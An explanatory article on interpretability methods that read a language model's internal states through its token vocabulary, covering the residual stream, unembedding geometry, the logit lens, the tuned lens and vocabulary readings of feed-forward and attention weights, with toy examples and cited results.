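# Token vocabularies as a readout for the internal states of language, vision and audio models

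## How models turn internal states into outputs

A neural network computes its output in stages. Each stage produces an internal state, a list of numbers that the next stage takes as input. It is hard to tell what a state represents because the numbers are unlabeled, and a state in a current language model has thousands of them. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain what happens inside trained networks, therefore need a way to translate states into terms people understand.

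A language model ends every step by scoring each item in a fixed list of text pieces, and it uses those scores to choose the next piece. A researcher can also score a state from the middle of the model against the same list and see which pieces rank highest. This is an example of a *readout*, which is any procedure that takes an internal state and returns scores over a set of named or numbered items. How reliable this readout is, and whether vision and audio models allow a similar one, depends a good deal on how these models produce their outputs.

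### One prompt through a language model

*A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) uses as an illustration the prompt "Mr Dursley was thin and bold. Mr D", which is short enough to follow by hand.

A program called a tokeniser first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are pieces of text from a fixed list called the model's *vocabulary*. Common words usually have their own token, while rarer ones are split into fragments. Here the tokeniser produces eleven tokens (Mr, D, urs, ley, was, thin, and, bold, the full stop, Mr, D), with the surname split into three. Each token has a number, and the model receives only these numbers, not the letters.

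The model then replaces each number with a vector, which it copies from the token's row in an embedding matrix. The matrix has V rows, one for each token in the vocabulary, and d columns, where d is the width of the model's states. Older models added another vector to encode the token's position in the text. Most current models encode position later, inside the attention computation (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*), so both occurrences of "Mr" start out as the same vector.

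From here on the model, nearly always a *transformer*, keeps one vector of d numbers at every token position and passes it up through a stack of layers. A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then works on each position by itself. Neither part overwrites the vector; each adds its output to what is already there:

$$h_i^{l} = h_i^{l-1} + a_i^{l} + f_i^{l}$$

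Here $h_i^l$ is the state at position i after layer l, and $a_i^l$ and $f_i^l$ are the contributions of attention and the feed-forward network. The running sum is called the *residual stream*. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a memory that all the layers share.

The Dursley prompt, which Rai and colleagues take from 2021 work by Elhage and colleagues on a toy model, shows why that description fits. Attention consists of several heads running in parallel. One head adds information about the previous token, "D", to the vector at "urs". When "D" appears again, a head in a later layer matches it to that information and adds a vector that raises the score of "urs" as the next token. The earlier head's result reaches the later head through the residual stream.

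Each attention and feed-forward block adds its output to the token's state, so the final state is the token's original vector plus all of these outputs. Researchers can therefore ask how much each output affected the final prediction, which Zhang and colleagues consider critical for interpretability work.

After the last layer, L, the model takes the state at the final position, normalises it (that is, rescales it to a standard size) and multiplies it by the *unembedding matrix*, $W_U$:

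$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^{L}), \qquad W_U \in \mathbb{R}^{V \times d},\quad h^{L} \in \mathbb{R}^{d},\quad z \in \mathbb{R}^{V}$$

$W_U$ has one row per token, so z has one entry per token. Each entry is a *logit*, the dot product of that token's row with the normalised state. Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, put this in terms of older machine learning: everything below the last matrix extracts features, and the last matrix is an ordinary classifier whose classes happen to be tokens. The *softmax* function then turns logits into probabilities:

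$$p_v = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u=1}^{V} e^{z_u}}$$

With a vocabulary of three tokens and logits of 5, 3 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.01. The software running the model picks a token, appends it to the text, and runs the model again for the next one.

Real models are much bigger than that. The configuration file for Qwen3.5-9B, an open model from Alibaba, on the model-hosting site Hugging Face gives d = 4,096, V = 248,320 and 32 layers. $W_U$ alone holds about a billion numbers, and the model has roughly 61 tokens for every coordinate of a state. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 93 layers, states 7,168 numbers wide and about 160,000 tokens, according to its model card, *Kimi K3*. *Softmax Reparameterization for Output-Head Quantization* (Kadav, Flores and colleagues, 2026), a paper on compressing output matrices, lists the dimensions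 of models from 23 families. V exceeds d in all of them, by a factor of about 10 to 125. Vocabularies have also grown quickly. Meta's Llama 2 had 32,000 entries in 2023, and Llama 4 had 202,048 in 2025. Some entries don't correspond to text. A few rows are padding, and Qwen's vocabulary includes a placeholder for an image.

The V = 248,320 logits cannot vary independently because they are all computed from the same d = 4,096 numbers. Researchers call this the softmax bottleneck, and *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) adds a separate prediction pathway to ease it. The bottleneck limits prediction less than it might seem to, since Godey and Artzi prove that a model with d as small as 2 can in principle rank the right token first and give it the right probability. The shortage of dimensions causes more trouble for reading a state. At most d vectors can be mutually perpendicular in d dimensions,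 so the rows of $W_U$ must overlap, and a state that scores high on one token will tend to score high on others with similar rows. The same state can also be written as a mixture of token rows in infinitely many ways, a point that Gurnee and colleagues make about a related set of vectors.

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so adding 10 to each of the three logits above leaves the probabilities unchanged. Kadav and colleagues point out that subtracting any fixed vector from every row of $W_U$ changes every logit for a given state by the same amount, and so changes no prediction. The predictions therefore determine how a token's row differs from the other rows, but not the direction in which it points. The average row, which is the part common to all of them, accounts for 14% of the summed squares of the matrix in Qwen3.5-4B, 16% in Microsoft's Phi-4-mini and 3% in Google's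 Gemma 3. This shared part doesn't affect how tokens rank by logit, but the angle between a state and a token's row partly reflects this arbitrary offset.

Kadav and colleagues found that, across about 8,000 positions in Wikipedia articles, Phi-4-mini gave on average 98.75% of its 200,064 tokens a probability below one in a million. Those nearly 198,000 tokens shared about 0.2% of the total probability, while the few tokens above 1% held 85%. The few most probable tokens are therefore a fair summary of what the model does with its final state, but they may not be for states in the middle layers.

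A researcher can still apply $W_U$ at layer 10 as easily as at layer 32, because the state has d numbers at every layer and $W_U$ accepts any d numbers. The *logit lens*, the first readout of this kind, does this. The matrix always returns a ranked list of tokens, even for random numbers, which is why the evidence for such readouts matters so much.

Some of the newest models complicate the picture of a single running sum. Kimi K3 uses *attention residuals*, which *Depth Memory* (2026) writes as

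$$x_l = \sum_{i=0}^{l-1} \alpha_{l,i}\, v_i$$

where $x_l$ is the input to layer l, $v_0$ is the token's embedding and the other $v_i$ are the outputs of earlier layers. The weights $\alpha_{l,i}$ sum to one and differ from layer to layer, so each layer works from its own blend of what came before. Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, adds that DeepSeek V4 alters the same path differently, by making it wider. In models like these a researcher first has to decide which vector counts as "the state".

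### Probes, sparse autoencoders, steering and codebooks

Instead of scoring a state against the vocabulary, a researcher can train a *linear probe* on labelled examples, such as a few thousand sentences marked true or false. The researcher records the model's state $h$ for each sentence and trains one linear map, $s = Ah + b$, to predict the label from the state. Because the researcher chooses the labels, a probe can be used to test for a very specific property, but it cannot reveal a category that nobody thought of. A successful probe shows only that the information is present in the state, and the model may not use it.

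A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without labels. It is a network trained to rewrite each state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. In the form that Zhang and colleagues give, with the symbols adapted slightly, it computes

$$a = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,a + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

and training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert a\rVert_1$. The first term penalises a poor copy of the state, and the other penalises the use of many entries at once. The dictionary is typically 16 to 128 times as large as d. For a state of 4,096 numbers that means between 65,536 and 524,288 entries, much the same range as a vocabulary. The entries, called features, come out numbered and without names, so somebody has to look at the inputs that activate feature 31,207 and think of a description. The copy is also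 imperfect, and Zhang and colleagues warn that small errors can accumulate and pull the model away from its original behaviour.

*Steering* changes a model's internal state to see how the output changes. While the model runs, the researcher replaces the state h with $h + \alpha v$, where v is a chosen vector and α sets its strength. The vector might come from a probe, an SAE feature or a token's row in $W_U$. Steering is a useful check on labels. If adding the direction labeled "Paris" never makes the model more likely to write about Paris, the label is suspect.

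Then there is the *codebook*, a learned finite list of vectors $c_1, \dots, c_K$. A model that uses one replaces a continuous vector h by its nearest entry:

$$k = \arg\min_j \lVert h - c_j \rVert$$

The quantiser keeps only the index k, so the difference between h and $c_k$ is lost. A codebook with 1,024 entries reduces each vector to ten bits. An image or a recording becomes a sequence of whole numbers, as text does after tokenisation, but there is no dictionary in which to look up what a number such as 517 means.

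### What goes into other models, and what comes out

Each position in a text holds one item from a finite list, but pictures and sounds have no such list. Qwen3.5-9B, which also accepts images, converts them to vectors with a separate network called the vision encoder. According to the model's configuration, the encoder cuts a picture into *patches* of 16 by 16 pixels, each amounting to 768 numbers because every pixel has three colour values. It carries each patch through 27 layers as a vector of 1,152 numbers, then merges each two-by-two block of neighbouring patches into one vector of 4,096 numbers, the width of a token's embedding. A picture of 512 by 512 pixels therefore enters the language model as 256 vectors, which sit in the sequence alongside the vectors for words. These image vectors are not rows of the embedding matrix, so they can lie almost anywhere in the space, whereas a text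 position starts from one of 248,320 possible vectors.

A typical speech model also represents its input as continuous quantities. It slices the recording into overlapping *frames*, each a few hundredths of a second long, and describes each frame by its energy in several dozen frequency bands.

Outputs vary more than inputs do:

| Model type | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Token numbers | A score for every token |
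| Vision-language model | Token numbers and continuous image vectors | A score for every token |
| Image classifier | Pixels or patches | A score for every class in a fixed list |
| CLIP image encoder | Patches | One vector (an embedding), to compare with the vectors of captions |
| Diffusion image generator | Random noise and a text prompt | Pixels |
| Image-token generator | Text tokens and earlier image codes | A score for every codebook entry |
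| Speech recogniser | Audio frames | A score for every item in a transcription vocabulary |
| Speech encoder trained without transcripts | Audio frames | Vectors, which clustering can sort into numbered speech units |

Five of these eight map their internal states to a fixed list of items. Tokens and classes have names, while image codes have only numbers. An image classifier's list covers only the categories its makers picked, whereas a language model's tokens can be combined to spell out nearly anything people write about.

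That breadth makes a language model's output list an appealing guide to its internal states. Neuronpedia's *jacobian lens*, an online introduction to one of the newer readouts, uses the example "how many legs does the animal that spins webs have?" A Qwen model answers correctly without writing out any reasoning. The word "spider" appears in neither the question nor the answer, but the obvious way to answer is to identify the spider first, and the vocabulary includes a name for it. Does a labelled output list make a language model's internal states easier to read, and do image and audio models have such a list or a way to borrow one?

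## What would make a vocabulary a privileged way to read a model

Even random numbers produce a ranked list of tokens, so a plausible list is weak evidence that tokens are good terms for describing a state. A researcher could rank captions, class labels or the numbered features of a sparse autoencoder in much the same way, so there must be a further reason to prefer the vocabulary.

### One scheme behind the readouts

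Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LATENTLENS*, a paper on reading image vectors inside language models, give a scheme that covers them all. The researcher chooses a set of candidate descriptions and assigns each one a vector $r_j$. A similarity function f then compares the state h with every vector,

$$s_j = f(h, r_j),$$

and the readout returns the descriptions with the k highest scores.

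In the logit lens, the candidates are tokens, the vectors are the rows of $W_U$, and f is the dot product. The *embedding lens* keeps the tokens but uses their input vectors, the rows of the embedding matrix. Its f is the cosine, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths. LatentLens, proposed by Krojer and colleagues, replaces the tokens with words in context, whose vectors come from running about three million captions through the language model.

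Probes, sparse autoencoders and codebooks also fit the scheme. For a codebook, the candidates are code numbers and f is the negative distance, so the nearest entry scores highest. Some lenses correct the state before scoring it, and that correction can be counted as part of f. Krojer and colleagues point out that the logit lens and embedding lens amount to linear probes whose weights come from the model instead of from labelled examples.

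### Why a state's coordinates have no meaning of their own

The most obvious list of directions for reading a state would be its d coordinate axes, because each coordinate might stand for something. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains when this is sensible to look for. A *basis* is a set of directions, such as the coordinate axes, from which one can build every state in exactly one way. The paper calls a basis *privileged* when something in the architecture makes the model's features more likely to line up with it. For instance, ReLU in a feed-forward network sets each negative coordinate to zero. Because it acts on the coordinates one at a time, it treats the axes differently from all other directions.

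The residual stream has nothing like this. Layers read from it by matrix multiplication and write to it by addition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that applying any invertible matrix $M$ to word embeddings, and $M^{-1}$ to the weights that read them, gives an identical model with different coordinates.

Some axes do stand out in trained models. In large transformers, a few coordinates take values up to 20 times larger than any other. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, found 20 to 60 such outliers in a typical layer of a small model with 1,280 coordinates. They then randomly rotated every matrix in a version of the model whose normalisation treats all directions alike, and its loss barely changed. Models trained with random rotations built in performed as well as the original and had no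 outliers in the residual stream. They tentatively attribute the outliers to Adam, the training algorithm, which rescales its updates one coordinate at a time. The outliers seem to be a side effect of training that the model doesn't need to perform well.

The logits do have a privileged basis, because each one belongs to a single token. $W_U$ connects them to the model's internal state, whose coordinates have no such labels, by giving each token a direction in that state's space. This is the best reason to treat the vocabulary as a privileged way to read the model, but it is a narrow one.

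### Cat, dog and car in two dimensions

The token vectors are not themselves a basis, because they outnumber the dimensions. Mathematicians call such a set *overcomplete*. Take a toy model with two dimensions and three tokens, cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and car (−1, 1), and a state of (2, 1). The dot products give cat a score of 2, dog 1 and car −1. The state is also a sum of token vectors, in more than one way:

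$$(2,1) = 2\,\text{cat} + 1\,\text{dog} = 3\,\text{cat} + 1\,\text{car}$$

The combination $(2+t)\,\text{cat} + (1-t)\,\text{dog} + t\,\text{car}$ gives the same state for any t. Car has the lowest score of the three but still appears in valid combinations, so a token's score does not measure how much of that token the state "contains". To choose one combination, a researcher needs an extra rule, such as preferring the smallest total amount, which here selects two cats and a dog.

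Now stretch the first axis by a factor of 2. The state becomes (4, 1). To keep the model's predictions the same, the first coordinate of every token vector must shrink by half:

| | Original coordinates | First axis stretched by 2 |
|---|---|---|
| State | (2, 1) | (4, 1) |
| Cat, dog, car | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) | (0.5, 0), (0, 1), (−0.5, 1) |
| Scores | 2, 1, −1 | 2, 1, −1 |
| Cosine of cat and car | −0.71 | −0.45 |
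| Smallest recipe | 2 cat + 1 dog | 8 cat + 1 dog |

The scores stay put while the angle and the recipe change. In general, if the state becomes $Mh$ and each token vector w becomes $M^{-\top}w$, then

$$(M^{-\top}w)^\top (Mh) = w^\top M^{-1} M h = w^\top h.$$

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, apply this argument to a related set of token vectors and conclude that only the pairings of token vectors with changes to the state are intrinsic to the model. The angles between token vectors stay the same only if M is a rotation, possibly with a uniform change of scale. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same freedom to express states and output vectors in a shared space without changing any next-token probability.

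This matters for readouts that use cosines. If the first axis shrinks to a quarter of its length instead, the state becomes (0.5, 1) and its cosine is 0.45 with cat and 0.89 with dog. A cosine readout now returns dog, although cat still has twice dog's score and the model's prediction has not changed.

Normalisation in real models may be a reason to allow only rotations, and not arbitrary stretches, because it divides by ordinary length, which rotations preserve. But normalisation usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which is itself a stretch, and it isn't obvious whether to measure angles before or after that step. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) finds the same ambiguity in the popular idea that models represent concepts as directions. It concludes that this idea is a family of hypotheses that differ over which representations they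 treat as the same.

There is a way to define angles that no change of coordinates can alter. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) uses the *causal inner product*, which replaces the ordinary dot product of two output vectors with

$$\langle w, w' \rangle = w^\top \Sigma^{-1} w',$$

where Σ is the covariance of the output vectors across the vocabulary. Stretching the space stretches Σ too, and the two effects cancel. The aim is to make concepts that can vary independently come out roughly perpendicular. Σ counts a rare fragment as heavily as a common word, however, and this has a cost for weak directions.

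### Four questions to ask of any list

The LessWrong post *coordinate free interpretability theory* requires interpretability tools in general to be independent of coordinates. Taken strictly, this requirement leaves very little structure to interpret, and the post then considers where a preferred coordinate system might come from. One of its suggestions is the data, with the drawback that researchers would be importing their own knowledge instead of using what the network learned. A vocabulary is partly imported in this way, since engineers fix its entries before training, but training determines the vectors for those entries.

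Whether such a list deserves special trust comes down to four questions:

1. Is the list built into the model's own output?
2. Do its items already mean something to people?
3. Does it cover what the model represents?
4. Does the model's computation use those directions?

For a language model, the answer to the first question is yes, at least at the last layer, where the model computes exactly these scores. Most tokens are also meaningful, though a fragment such as "urs" means little by itself.

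Coverage is harder to judge. The scores on all of a model's tokens determine nearly everything in a state, but nobody can read a quarter of a million scores. Coverage therefore depends on whether the few highest-scoring tokens name what the state contains. For example, a state might record that the current sentence is inside a quotation, and there may be no suitable word for that.

The hardest question is whether the model computes with the vocabulary's directions, and a plausible list of tokens can't answer it. At layer 10, the model may store "spider" along a different direction from the one $W_U$ assigns to the word, or it may use the $W_U$ direction only to output the word. Steering can test this. If replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the number of legs in the answer from eight to six, the model would be using the direction to reason as well as to choose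 a word.

Other vocabularies have different strengths. An image generator's codebook is built into its output, but its entries mean nothing to people. Captions are easy to understand, but an image classifier doesn't output them. A sparse autoencoder's features are unnamed, but they should cover more of a model's internal states because they are trained to fit those states.

### Input vectors or output vectors

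A token normally has two vectors, one in the embedding matrix and one in $W_U$, so "the direction for cat" is ambiguous. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, compared the two vectors in several models that learn the matrices separately and found them close to perpendicular.

Elhage and colleagues (2021) give the likely reason. A transformer with no layers multiplies a token's input vector directly by $W_U$, so it can at best learn which tokens tend to follow which. The input vector for "Barack" should therefore score high on the output vector for "Obama". There is no reason for it to score high on the output vector for "Barack", because names seldom follow themselves. Elhage and colleagues therefore warn against treating $W_U$ as the inverse of the embedding matrix, despite the name "unembedding".

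At the very start of a model, the two vocabularies can therefore produce different readings of the same state. The embedding lens returns the input token, "Barack", with a cosine of exactly 1, while the logit lens may well return a possible next token, "Obama". Krojer and colleagues consider it unclear which space is more natural for comparison, and note that the logit lens tends to work best in later layers. The case for output vectors is stronger at the end of the model, where the scores they produce are the model's actual output scores. In the middle layers, neither set of vectors has a comparable guarantee.

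Some models are *tied*, meaning they use the same matrix for input and output token vectors. Guha found that the angles among token vectors in tied models resemble those among output vectors in untied ones. Tying also gives slightly more reason to treat angles as meaningful. An input vector is itself a state, so a stretch that doubles its first coordinate halves that of the output vector. In general, only rotations, which preserve angles, keep the two vectors equal.

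### Directions that the output matrix barely amplifies

According to Elhage and colleagues, the input and output vectors of large models lie mostly within a small fraction of the available dimensions, which leaves the rest free for layers to pass information to one another. Directions that $W_U$ hardly amplifies may therefore still affect the prediction.

Xu (2026), in *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, tested this assumption. A singular value decomposition of $W_U$ yields a set of perpendicular directions, ranked by how far a step of fixed length along each one moves the logits. Xu measured the effect of a change in two ways. If $\delta_u$ is the change in token u's logit, then

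$$D = \frac{1}{V}\sum_{u<v}(\delta_u-\delta_v)^2, \qquad K \approx \frac{1}{2}\sum_{u<v}p_u\,p_v\,(\delta_u-\delta_v)^2.$$

D is the squared distance the logits move, after removing any shift common to all of them, and it counts every pair of tokens equally. K measures the change in the predicted probabilities and, for small changes, weights each pair by how probable both tokens are. Suppose a model gives "cup" and "glass" a probability of one half each after "She poured the milk into the". Raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε gives $D = 2\varepsilon^2$ and $K \approx \varepsilon^2/2$. The same change to two very improbable tokens gives the same D, but K is almost zero.

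Xu took the final states of ten models on 1,024 web documents each and replaced the states' component along the weakest 5% of directions with an average value. This moved the logits less than random changes of the same length did, but changed the predictions several times as much. The most probable token changed in 25 to 48% of documents, depending on the model, compared with 10 to 29% for the random changes. A large share of the difference between a model's two leading candidates, which might be words like "cup" and "glass" that fit the same place in a sentence, lay along the weak directions.

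Removing the strongest 5% of directions raised the loss at least as much as removing the weak ones in nine of the ten models, so the weak directions are not the most important overall. A tenth of the documents accounted for most of the extra loss from removing the weak directions. Which directions count as weak also depends on the coordinates, but the result held in all but the smallest model when Xu used the raw matrix without the normalisation's learned weights.

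Two states can therefore lie close together and still lead to different words. The causal inner product does not solve this problem. Xu shows that the squared length it gives a change to the state is D divided by V, so it also gives most of its weight to pairs of tokens that the model would never choose. Xu's measurements cover only the final state, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. Later computation could amplify a direction in an earlier layer that has little effect through $W_U$, and a readout that applies $W_U$ at that layer would miss it.

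## Reading states and weights with the logit lens and tuned lens

In 2020 a researcher writing as nostalgebraist took states from the middle of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model, and applied the model's output matrix to them. The top tokens often made sense as guesses about the next word. The blog post, *interpreting GPT*, named this method the logit lens. Most later vocabulary readouts either correct the method or apply it to something other than a state.

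### The logit lens on one passage

To use the logit lens, a researcher runs the model on a text, saves the state at one layer and position, and treats it as if it were the final state:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h^l)$$

Sorting the resulting scores gives the reading, a ranked list of tokens. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers, states of 1,600 numbers and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so each position in a text yields 48 lists, each ranking the whole vocabulary.

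nostalgebraist read part of the abstract of the paper that introduced GPT-3. After "model with 175", the top token in early layers was "million". Later layers settled on a comma, although the text continues with "billion". After "an aut", an early reading was "oreceptor", and later layers changed it to "oregressive", which correctly completes "autoregressive". The very first layers often gave tokens with no visible relation to the text. Somewhat later the readings were words of the right part of speech or register, and by the middle layers the model's eventual choice usually ranked near the top.

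Another prompt shows how much a reading depends on position. Its first sentence says that people sometimes use "plasma" to mean a state of matter, and its second breaks off after "Other times, when people say". GPT-2 correctly predicts "plasma" next, but at the last position the word ranks poorly until the final few layers. At the position where "plasma" first occurs, it ranks unusually well throughout the layers. The model seems to hold the word there and copy it to the last position only near the end, so a researcher who read only the last position would have missed that the word was present earlier.

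A simple way to check the procedure is to apply the lens to the final state, where it must reproduce the model's own prediction. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of wrong answers in language models, reports that an earlier version of its code failed this check because it normalised the state twice. In Alibaba's Qwen3 base models, the lens then agreed with the model's top token in at most 34% of cases. After the correction, it agreed in 98 to 100% of cases, and the remaining disagreements were exact ties.

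### Why an unfinished state can be readable

The final state is the current state plus everything that later layers add:

$$z = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\Big(h^l + \sum_{k=l+1}^{L} (a^k + f^k)\Big)$$

The logit lens sets the sum to zero, so it shows what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. This assumption is mild two layers from the end but drastic at layer 3.

The middle layers are readable only if they use roughly the same directions as the last layer, which the architecture doesn't guarantee. A model could rotate its states at every layer without losing information or changing its predictions, and the lens would return nonsense. nostalgebraist gives two reasons why training tends not to produce such a model. First, a layer that adds nothing leaves the state unchanged, so the model keeps the old directions by default and would have to learn to rotate them. Second, training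 usually penalises the sum of the squared weights, which favours many small changes over one large one. For example, one step of length 1 adds a penalty of 1, while two steps of length ½ add ¼ each, or ½ in total.

These tendencies vary between model families. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues found that the logit lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model similar in design to GPT-3. The lens also did badly on BLOOM, a multilingual model, and on the smallest of Meta's OPT models. In more than half the layers of those two, the top token was often the one the model had just read rather than a prediction of the next one, whereas the lens's readings of GPT-2 almost never resembled the input.

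### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues trace the failures to two causes. The toy model with the tokens cat (1, 0), dog (0, 1) and car (−1, 1) can illustrate both if we ignore normalisation. A middle-layer state of (2, 1) gives the tokens scores of 2, 1 and −1. Suppose the later layers add (0, 3) on average, whatever the text. The final scores are then typically 2, 4 and 2, so the logit lens underrates dog and car by three points on average. Adding (0, 3) to the state before reading it removes this average error.

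The other cause is that directions drift from layer to layer. If the middle layer stores on its first axis what the last layer stores on its second, the lens will read cat as dog, and a matrix that swaps the axes will correct the error. In real models, part of the drift comes from the outlier coordinates that Elhage and colleagues studied. Two of them appear abruptly at layer 4 of Pythia 12B, one of a family of open models built for research.

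The tuned lens learns both corrections for each layer, as a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$:

$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h^l) = W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(A_l h^l + b_l)$$

A matrix followed by a shift is called an affine map. Training leaves the model itself untouched and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$, starting from a matrix that changes nothing. It minimises the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q_l) = \sum_v p_v \log \frac{p_v}{q_{l,v}},$$

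where p is the model's final distribution over tokens and $q_l$ is the one the lens produces. The divergence is zero only when the two agree. For a model with states of 4,096 numbers, $A_l$ has about 17 million entries, far fewer than a new output matrix would need. Belrose and colleagues could fit a full set of maps in under an hour on eight graphics processors.

"Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" compares the two lenses by perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely tokens a prediction leaves open. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens throughout the Pythia family and in GPT-NeoX-20B. The paper also measures bias by averaging each lens's predictions over many texts and comparing the result with the model's average final prediction. In most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the logit lens was off by 4 to 5 bits, so it gave the tokens the model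 favours about 16 to 32 times too little probability, as a geometric average. For comparison, the average predictions of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B differ by 0.0068 bits. The tuned lens removed most of the bias.

*Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) traces how a model gets from "best" to "worst" by reading what individual parts of each layer add to the residual stream. The relevant parts are legible only at layers 9 to 11 with the logit lens, but from layer 3 with the tuned lens. A feed-forward unit at layer 3 already promotes "worst", and another at layer 5 reads as "opposite".

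### How a trained map gets ahead of the model

The training loss rewards a tuned lens for predicting the final output by whatever means the state allows. If the map could take any form, the best reading of a state h would be

$$q_l^*(v \mid h) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_v \mid h^l = h\,\big],$$

the average final prediction over all the texts that lead to that state. This average doesn't distinguish a conclusion the model has already reached from one that later layers nearly always reach from the same starting point.

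The clearest case is layer 0, where the state holds only the current token. A tuned lens there can learn to return "Obama" for "Barack", because the model's final prediction after "Barack" is usually "Obama", even though no layer has run yet. In the question about the legs of the animal that spins webs, a middle state might contain "spider" but not yet the number. If states with "spider" and "legs" usually lead to "eight", the lens can learn to return "eight" for them, and the reader won't see the intermediate step "spider".

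Gurnee and colleagues report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the output when a prompt requires unspoken intermediate steps. They consider it less useful for studying such steps than the plain logit lens or their own Jacobian lens, which uses a layer's average causal effect on later states instead of a fitted prediction.

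Belrose and colleagues addressed a related problem. A probe trained on correct answers can learn facts that are absent from the model, so they trained the tuned lens on the model's own predictions. The lens can still learn to produce results that the model computes only in later layers, and their causal test doesn't rule this out. They found the directions that most affect the lens's output, erased each one from the model's states, and measured how much the model's output changed. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens relies on information that the model also uses. But erasing "spider" would change the answer "eight" in both outputs, whether or not the model had computed the number by that layer.

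The same doubt applies to "worst" at layer 3, though less to "opposite", which is not the answer. It also applies to a finding in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025), which used the tuned lens on four models and concluded that early layers produce statistical guesses that later layers refine. In Pythia-6.9B, the top token at the first layer was one of the ten most frequent tokens over 75% of the time, compared with 33% for final predictions, and later layers changed about 80% of these readings. The lens would produce much the same pattern if it could extract almost no information from the early states, because its best output would then be the tokens the model predicts most often, and $b_l$ can produce those regardless of the state. Gupta and colleagues report control experiments intended to show that the readings reflect information in the early layers.

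Their evidence from later layers is stronger. On multiple-choice questions, the tuned lens shows the letters A to D rising to the top ranks in the first half of the model and then competing. To check this without the lens, Gupta and colleagues copied a state from a sentiment task, where the answers are "positive" and "negative", into a run on a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter when they copied the state at an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they copied it at a later one. This change came at about the depth where the lens shows the letters starting to compete.

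Lenses can also reveal correct answers that the model fails to output. *On the Tip of the Tongue* examined questions that Qwen3 base models got wrong. The logit lens recovered the right answer for 27 to 33% of them, and a tuned lens for 34 to 41%. A separately trained probe recovered it for 25 to 28%, but a probe trained on shuffled labels did so for 12 to 14%, so some of these successes are probably due to chance.

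In current work, the tuned lens is therefore best suited to finding how early the final output becomes predictable. The logit lens is still useful for a quick first look, mainly at later layers. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such tools for non-experts, warns that later layers may overwrite the top token at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top token.

### Feed-forward neurons and attention matrices

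Any vector that a model adds to the residual stream has the right length to multiply by $W_U$, and researchers soon applied the method to the model's weights. These readings need no input text. The main variants, with vectors inside matrices written as rows, are:

| What is read | Multiplication | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward value vector v | $W_U v$ | Tokens the neuron promotes |
| Feed-forward key vector k | $W_U k$ | Tokens linked to what activates it |
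| Attention value–output matrix | $W_U W_{VO} W_U^\top$ | A score for each pair of attended token and promoted token |
| Attention query–key matrix | $W_U W_{QK} W_U^\top$ | A score for each pair of attending token and attended token |
| Gradient of the second feed-forward matrix | $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(\delta)$ | Lowest scores mark the tokens a training step promotes |
| SAE feature direction d | $W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(d)$ | Tokens the feature promotes |

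The first row comes from Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*. A feed-forward network consists of thousands of neurons. Each compares the state with its key vector, which gives a coefficient $m_i$, and adds its value vector $v_i$ in that amount:

$$f = \sum_i m_i v_i$$

If $w$ is a token's row in $W_U$, neuron $i$ multiplies that token's probability, before normalization, by $e^{m_i\, w \cdot v_i}$. An exponent of 2 multiplies the token's probability by about seven relative to that of a token the neuron doesn't affect.

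Geva and colleagues sampled ten value vectors from each layer of a small GPT-2 and of WikiLM, a model trained on Wikipedia. Graduate students in language processing studied the top 30 tokens of each vector and marked any pattern shared by at least four tokens. One list included "drinks, coffee, tea, soda, burgers, bar, sushi". The patterns covered 37% of the top tokens in GPT-2 and 55% in WikiLM, compared with 16% and 23% for random vectors. People therefore find some patterns in arbitrary lists too.

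The neurons' combined output was much harder to read. Excluding punctuation and function words, only 12% of its top tokens in GPT-2 and 20% in WikiLM fitted a pattern, no more than for random vectors. So a layer's output can be unreadable even when its individual neurons are partly readable. The labels given to individual neurons have some causal support, since Geva and colleagues cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half by strengthening just ten value vectors.

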